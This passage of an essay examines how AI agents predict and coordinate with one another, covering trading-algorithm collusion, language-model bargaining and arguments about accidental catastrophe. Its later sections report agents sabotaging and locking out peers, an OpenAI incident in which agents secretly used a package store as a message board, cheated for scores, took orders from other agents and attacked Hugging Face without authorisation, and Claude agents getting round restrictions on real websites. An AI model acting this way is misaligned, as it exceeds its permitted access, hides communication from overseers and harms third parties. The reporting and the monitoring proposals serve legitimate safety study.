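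The rest of the time, both orders reach the same auction and the firms compete on price. If A bids £10.02 for the share worth £10.05, B can bid £10.03, which pushes the price towards £10.05. Most of the gain then goes to the seller, who also has more time to cancel the old order.

Batch auctions would routinely interrupt trading, as a pause in the E-mini did once in 2010. They would remove most of the reward for being slightly faster, so firms would have less reason to spend money on speed. They wouldn't make anyone better at predicting the other bids, and a firm with a better estimate of the share's value would still have an advantage.

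### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also gain by adapting to each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learned to collude without communicating or being told to cooperate.

In the main version, two speculators know exactly what an asset is worth. They trade alongside investors who don't, some of whom place random orders. The more the speculators buy, the higher the price they pay. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If the random orders cancel out, the possible results include these:

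| A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 3 | 3 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Buying four units each is the Nash equilibrium. Both would earn more if each bought three, but then either could gain by buying more while the other still bought three. They can sustain the better result only if each has a reason not to buy more.

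The speculators in Dou and colleagues' study were programs that used Q-learning, the method in the earlier network games. Each program keeps a table of its estimated earnings from every order size in every situation. Its inputs are the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and it sometimes places a random order to test the result. It has no information about who its rivals are or how they trade.

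#### Reacting to the last price

When there was little random trading, the programs developed a price-trigger strategy. The last price showed roughly how much the speculators had traded. After a moderate price change, both programs held back. After an unusually large one, both traded aggressively for a period or two, which reduced their profits, and then held back again. A program that traded aggressively while the other held back would therefore gain briefly and lose afterwards.

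The programs learned this by trial and error. While both placed random orders, aggressive trading seemed most profitable. Once both traded aggressively, it earned less, and through occasional experiments they found that holding back was better after a moderate price change. Holding back then led to more moderate price changes, which reinforced the habit.

On average, the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have in competition, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. Dou and colleagues tested the explanation by adding an unexpected order to the market after the programs had finished learning. A very small order had no effect on what the programs did next, but larger ones set off similar bursts of aggressive trading. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

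#### A shared learning bias

When there was a lot of random trading, the last price revealed too little for this strategy to work. The programs still held back, but for a different reason.

Suppose a program tries a large purchase and the random traders happen to buy at the same time. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and it rarely tries such a purchase again, so it doesn't collect the results that would correct its low estimate. If the random traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and repeats the purchase until its estimate is close to the average result. Bad luck therefore affects its behavior for longer than good luck does. Luck affects large orders the most, so the programs give up on them too readily.

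Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". Only the price-trigger strategy involves anticipating a rival, and only in a limited sense. A program using it acts as if it expects aggressive trading after a large price change, but it has no model of its rival's aims or reasoning. A program with the learning bias anticipates nothing, and it could earn more by trading aggressively while its rival held back.

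In an earlier version of their paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) observe that this second kind of collusion depends on the speculators using equally naive algorithms. A speculator that upgraded its algorithm could therefore profit at the other's expense. If upgrades removed the bias from both algorithms, both speculators could earn less because they would go back to competing.

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative and leave the market less able to absorb other people's orders, and both weaken as more speculators join.

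### Speculators that plan a bubble

The programs in these experiments only react to the situation they are in. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes further work by Goldstein, Dou and Ji on programs that can also plan, by considering how a trade now will affect their opportunities later. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) covers the same work.

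The simulated market includes trend-followers, who buy after a price rise and sell after a fall. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy at an average of $104 and push the price to $108. The trend-followers then buy, taking the price to $112. The speculators sell to them at an average of $110, and the price falls back to $105. The speculators have made $6 a share, while the trend-followers hold shares worth less than they paid.

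In the simulations, the planning programs learned to inflate bubbles together without communicating. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this is harder than holding back. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one refuses to help inflate a bubble, it may never grow large, which leaves the others with little means of punishing the defector. The programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles or did the reverse, pushing a price too low before buying back.

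This is the clearest case here of agents looking ahead, because they anticipate how their trades will affect other investors and coordinate with similar programs to profit from it. A human trader might have the same problem as the trend-followers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) warns of "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents learn how people respond but people can't reliably anticipate the agents. That would give AI agents an advantage over people without helping the agents predict one another.

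### Language models that bargain

Experiments with language models show a similar advantage over weaker opponents. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and colleagues had models haggle over the prices of 100 real products, including electronics, cars and homes. One model represented a buyer with a budget, and another represented the seller. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 performed best overall. GPT-3.5, the oldest model tested, made the least money as a seller and paid the most as a buyer.

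A better model can win more from a weaker one, but that doesn't mean both sides gain when both upgrade. Suppose a seller would accept $800 for a laptop and a buyer would pay up to $1,000. A seller with a stronger model might get $950 from the buyer. If the buyer then gets the same model, the two still have only $200 to divide, so one can get a better price only if the other gets a worse one.

Both could gain if the upgrade prevented failed deals. If a deal is worth $200, weak agents that reach one three times in four share an average of $150, while strong agents that always reach one share the full $200. The agents don't have to outwit each other to benefit, which is a good argument for relative improvement. Zhu and colleagues also found agents that overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals, and better models might avoid those mistakes against any opponent.

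In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, answering quickly gave sellers a large advantage. In experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses, each customer's agent searched for businesses, received offers and chose one. These agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made speed of response an estimated 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as the quality of its offer.

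Here, responding faster helped the businesses because the customers' agents made a mistake, whereas in the London stock market the first order wins because the exchange's rules give it priority. Much the same remedy could still work. A customer's agent could wait for a fixed time, collect all the offers and compare them, as in a small batch auction. If every business sped up instead, one would still be first, and customers would have no better reason to choose it.

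The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers only when the search tool found suitable businesses for them. Their performance also fell sharply as the market grew. A model's success in a negotiation between two parties is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in a crowded market.

### Beating a rival and predicting a crowd

Most of these advantages depend on a difference between agents. The fastest high-frequency trader in Swedish stocks profited because the others were slower. o3 did well because it faced weaker negotiators, and the planning speculators did well because the trend-followers were simple. Trend-followers are also easy to predict because they don't randomise, whereas an opponent that randomises can resist even a rival with far more memory. An agent can also do well while the group does badly. Johnson's agents, for example, won most rounds while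 the system was overloaded.

The price-trigger strategy is a stronger case for relative improvement, because the two speculators have the same abilities and each can expect the other to hold back most of the time. Cooperating makes their joint behaviour easier to predict. This may be a realistic way for capable agents to cope with their peers without simulating one another.

It also requires demanding conditions. The main experiments had only two speculators, and the programs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, that is about eight months to 1,600 years. A simulation can be much faster, but the programs would still need realistic rivals to practise against, and the real rivals would have to keep behaving the same way afterwards.

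Learning to act together also doesn't guarantee that agents judge each other correctly. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, simulated Q-learning speculators who could attack a market, for example by betting against a currency. An attack succeeded only if enough of them joined. Each speculator saw a private, imperfect estimate of what a successful attack would pay, and learned how high that estimate had to be before it attacked.

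When the estimates were accurate, the speculators could end up attacking so readily that they lost money on average. Each would have done better by being more cautious, but none learned to be. When the estimates were poor, the speculators were too cautious and missed profits. Yang attributes this to programs judging an action by its average past results, which depended on what the others were doing at the time. That average can be a poor guide to what the others will do now, even after all the programs' behaviour has settled.

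Language models may be less uniform. *Ex Machina* (2026) simulates investors who must decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund before others do. Q-learning investors coordinated well, while language-model investors held differing beliefs about the situation, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. Differing beliefs could prevent a run on the fund, but they would also make it harder for each investor to predict one.

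The planning speculators may foresee a bubble's collapse because they cause it, but the trend-followers don't, and the market becomes less stable. If the trend-followers could plan too, they might sell before the peak or refuse to buy. The speculators would then have nobody to sell to at $110, and would have to predict what all the other planners in the market were about to do.

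## Whether superhuman agents could still cause a catastrophe by accident

A trading program that misjudges its peers usually just loses money. The same mistake could do far more harm if the agents were running power grids or weapons. Pinker and others doubt that a highly capable agent would cause a disaster by mistake. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent able to cause a catastrophe is very competent.
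2. A very competent agent foresees the large effects of its actions.
3. An agent that foresees a catastrophe and doesn't want one avoids causing it.
4. Therefore, an agent able to cause a catastrophe won't cause one by accident.

The second premise is reasonable for an AI in charge of a dam. Water doesn't react to forecasts, so an agent that understands the dam well enough to run it can also work out that opening the gates would flood the town.

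### When the effects run through other agents

Suppose AI agents manage the bank deposits of thousands of companies. When one agent withdraws its company's money, others may notice and do the same. If each withdrawal triggers R more on average, and R is below 1, a single withdrawal leads to an average total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, withdrawals can keep growing until the bank runs out of money.

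A human treasurer might know only that R is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose an AI agent can narrow this to between 0.98 and 1.02. It still can't tell whether the withdrawals will stop at about 50 or could bring down the bank. If all the agents get better at spotting withdrawals, R may also rise, making last year's estimate too low. The second premise fails here even though every agent forecasts much better than a person.

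The premise fails because R is close to 1. If the agent knew that R was between 0.48 and 0.52, it could safely expect about two withdrawals in total. The premise is therefore weakest where agents react strongly to one another, and much of what an agent does doesn't involve such strong reactions.

Peers also weaken the first premise. Each agent in the example controls one company's money, so none could cause a banking crisis alone, and none needs exceptional ability to take part in one. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that errors that are acceptable in one system may compound in a network of agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a group of agents may cause harm that nobody could predict from knowledge of each member.

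Learning can become chaotic when many agents adapt to one another, but in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics among the most advanced AI systems. Most of the research they reviewed used simple learners in small, abstract games.

### Holding back when the outcome is uncertain

A very competent agent might recognise that it can't predict the outcome. In the bank example, an agent that knows R is close to 1 could leave the money where it is. The second premise could then be the weaker claim that a very competent agent either foresees the large effects of its actions or knows that it can't and acts cautiously.

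That would prevent many accidents, but inaction has effects too. The traders who withdrew from the market in 2010 protected themselves but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

Rooftop solar panels in Germany could have caused a similar problem on the power grid. The rules once required them to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, slightly more than the normal 50. This was sensible when there were few panels, but by 2011 there were so many that, on a sunny day, they could all have disconnected at once and removed more power than the grid's reserves could replace. In 2012 Germany began a programme to adjust existing systems so that they would disconnect at different frequencies.

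Engineers could find this problem before it caused a blackout because the panels followed a fixed, published rule. AI agents that decide for themselves when to hold back would be harder to check. An agent might reasonably think it could withdraw safely, since one missing participant rarely matters, but be wrong because many of its peers withdrew for the same reason.

### Communicating, making commitments and merging

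Agents might avoid these mistakes by talking to each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have advantages over people in coordinating, because agents can exchange information much faster, they may be copies of one model, and a single coordinator can deal directly with every member of a large group.

The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) give this view some support. In one, three copies of the same model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

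The stronger models were better at ending the conflict. The agents agreed on a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement at all. This is good evidence for relative improvement because all three agents in a run had the better model. But in some runs the Mythos agents made peace only after one had locked out the rest, which would be too late if the first move did permanent damage.

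In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, each checking up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might help such agents agree on rules, but that this would depend on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

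Even agents that can talk to each other may fail to share information the group needs. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one member. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models between 17% and 36%.

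Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence or from making each agent safe. Its results are slightly more hopeful, since Mythos 5 did best both at reaching truces and at sharing facts, but they come from a single company's models and from groups much smaller than a market.

#### Commitments

Agents that don't trust each other's promises might still make binding ones. If all the agents in the bank example were bound to leave their money in place, one unexpected withdrawal would trigger no others. AI agents may be unusually good at making binding promises. Hammond and colleagues note that one program could in theory read another's code, or run it in advance to see what it would do, although this has no practical uses yet. It would take a lot of computation for every agent to do this for all its peers.

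They also warn that a commitment can make a mistake worse. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Such a threat works best if nobody can call it off, but that also makes a false alarm more dangerous. AI agents might race to commit themselves first and end up with conflicting commitments.

#### Merging

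If all the agents merged into one, it would have no peers to predict, but it would still need to understand how its own parts interacted. A loose alliance of agents might not be able to do this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of specialised agents could together become able to do any task a person can, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. People might then rely on tests of the separate agents when they needed to test the group.

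### If one system is far ahead

A system far ahead of all others would have no peers, and it might be able to predict slower agents as a fast computer can simulate a slow one. Persistent shortfall would then not be an objection to the second premise, and the accident argument would depend on the older dispute between Pinker and Yudkowsky about whether a capable system would understand what people meant.

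Tomašev and colleagues expect many specialised agents that trade and work with one another, rather than a single system that does everything. They argue that the best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

A single dominant model could also be run as many equally fast agents. As Hammond and colleagues point out, software is easy to duplicate, so the owner of an expensive model can spread its cost over millions of copies. These copies might have different tasks or information. Anthropic's three agents were copies of one model, and they still came into conflict over the same program.

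### Why flash crashes were reversible

Prices in automated markets recovered within minutes in 2010 and 2014, but this offers limited reassurance because markets have several features that make recovery easier. The 2010 crash changed prices and the ownership of shares without damaging the companies. Slower investors were willing to buy, and a single exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

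A power grid is harder to pause than a market because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. On 14 August 2003, a series of failures cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most of the blackout spread within minutes, but some places waited days for power to return. AI agents weren't involved, but the blackout shows that a physical system can take much longer to recover than a market.

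Some damage from cyber operations is permanent. A company can restore a crashed server from a backup, but it can't re-secure stolen data that has been published. Also, no central operator can pause every network an attack might reach.

Military escalation may be the hardest case. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Hammond and colleagues report that its operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. That error involved only one automated system, but if both sides in a conflict had automated weapons, each system might treat the other's response as a new attack. There would be no neutral exchange to pause both sides, as there is in a market, and neither side could take back a strike.

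The danger therefore depends both on how well agents predict one another and on whether someone can stop them and repair the damage. A group of poor predictors can be safe if someone can do both, but even rare surprises may be unacceptable if nobody can stop the system.

### Foreseeing the harm and going ahead

An agent may also foresee a disaster and not care. Better predictions wouldn't prevent this kind of recklessness. The accident argument doesn't apply to it, because the argument's third premise covers only agents that don't want a catastrophe.

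That premise can fail for another reason. Even if every agent in the bank example expects a run and would prefer to avoid one, each may still withdraw its money, because leaving it in the bank wouldn't stop the others from withdrawing theirs. Together, those withdrawals would cause the run.

Several researchers worry more about this kind of failure than about poor forecasting. Hammond and colleagues, citing Andrew Critch and David Krueger among others, point out that agents can each serve their users faithfully and still come into conflict if the users' interests differ. In a 2021 essay, Critch imagined companies that automate one job after another, trade increasingly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. None of the companies intends harm, but any that slowed down would lose business to its competitors.

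### The message board at OpenAI

An incident in 2026 combined several of these failures. OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead used an internal store of software packages as a message board to swap discoveries and divide up work. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

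According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. CyberScoop quotes a description of the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

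#### An outage that no agent needed

The closest thing to an accident happened before the break-in, when the agents used the software store so heavily that by 4 July it had stopped working. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outage led OpenAI to investigate, and that it then found the agents had compromised the store. The company's repairs also wiped the message board.

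The outage therefore hurt the agents themselves, who lost a service they relied on and their means of communication. It resembles an overload in a crowding game and Anthropic's flooded job queue, except that it happened in a company's working systems. OpenAI doesn't report whether any agent saw the outage coming, so it doesn't prove a persistent shortfall. It also did little lasting harm, and within days the agents had built another message board by a different method.

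The agents kept getting in each other's way after that, even though they could communicate. In one message, an agent complained that another group's frequent updates were blocking its own group's work and that the other group had ignored requests to pause.

#### A deliberate break-in

The attack on Hugging Face was not an accident in this sense, because some agents recognised that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. One hesitated over causing real harm until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. It treated the message as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

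The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. But they had read the public version of the test and believed that their test would also check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do. The agents shared this mistaken belief on the message board, and many continued the attack for days without improving their scores.

In this case the agents lacked foresight as well as being reckless, but they had misjudged a fixed scoring program, not the behaviour of their peers. They then spread the mistake and encouraged one another to act on it. OpenAI lists four causes: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. Only the last two require more than one agent.

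#### Single agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes simpler incidents. Claude agents submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data or their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

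To prevent these incidents, an agent would have to recognise that a form was real or that a restriction applied to it, but it wouldn't have to predict what a crowd of agents would do. A developer could test for this with one agent at a time. Such a test might not reveal how the hesitant agent at OpenAI would behave, because that agent stopped when left to its own judgment and continued when a peer told it to.

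Even single-agent incidents can be hard to find. In September, Anthropic reported that its earlier search for cybersecurity incidents had missed a set of records that included a fourth incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity.

### Making groups of agents safer

Several proposals aim to limit the damage a group of agents could cause without predicting everything the group will do. Hammond and colleagues suggest automatically pausing the agents and returning them to earlier strategies if their behaviour goes outside set limits. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit how many agents can interact, or stagger updates so that the agents don't all change at once.

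Tomašev and colleagues recommend four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents interact, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would separate these markets from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check agents' outputs before those outputs affect the outside world.

The OpenAI incident shows that separation can fail, because the agents used a service inside their restricted environment to reach each other and then the internet. Tomašev and colleagues expect some layers of protection to fail, but argue that the layers can still work together if their failures are mostly independent. Agents that share what they learn can help one another through each layer, which makes the failures less likely to be independent.

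Monitoring might have worked better. OpenAI later ran records of the incident through its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, and found that it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its other training runs this way, but not these tests.
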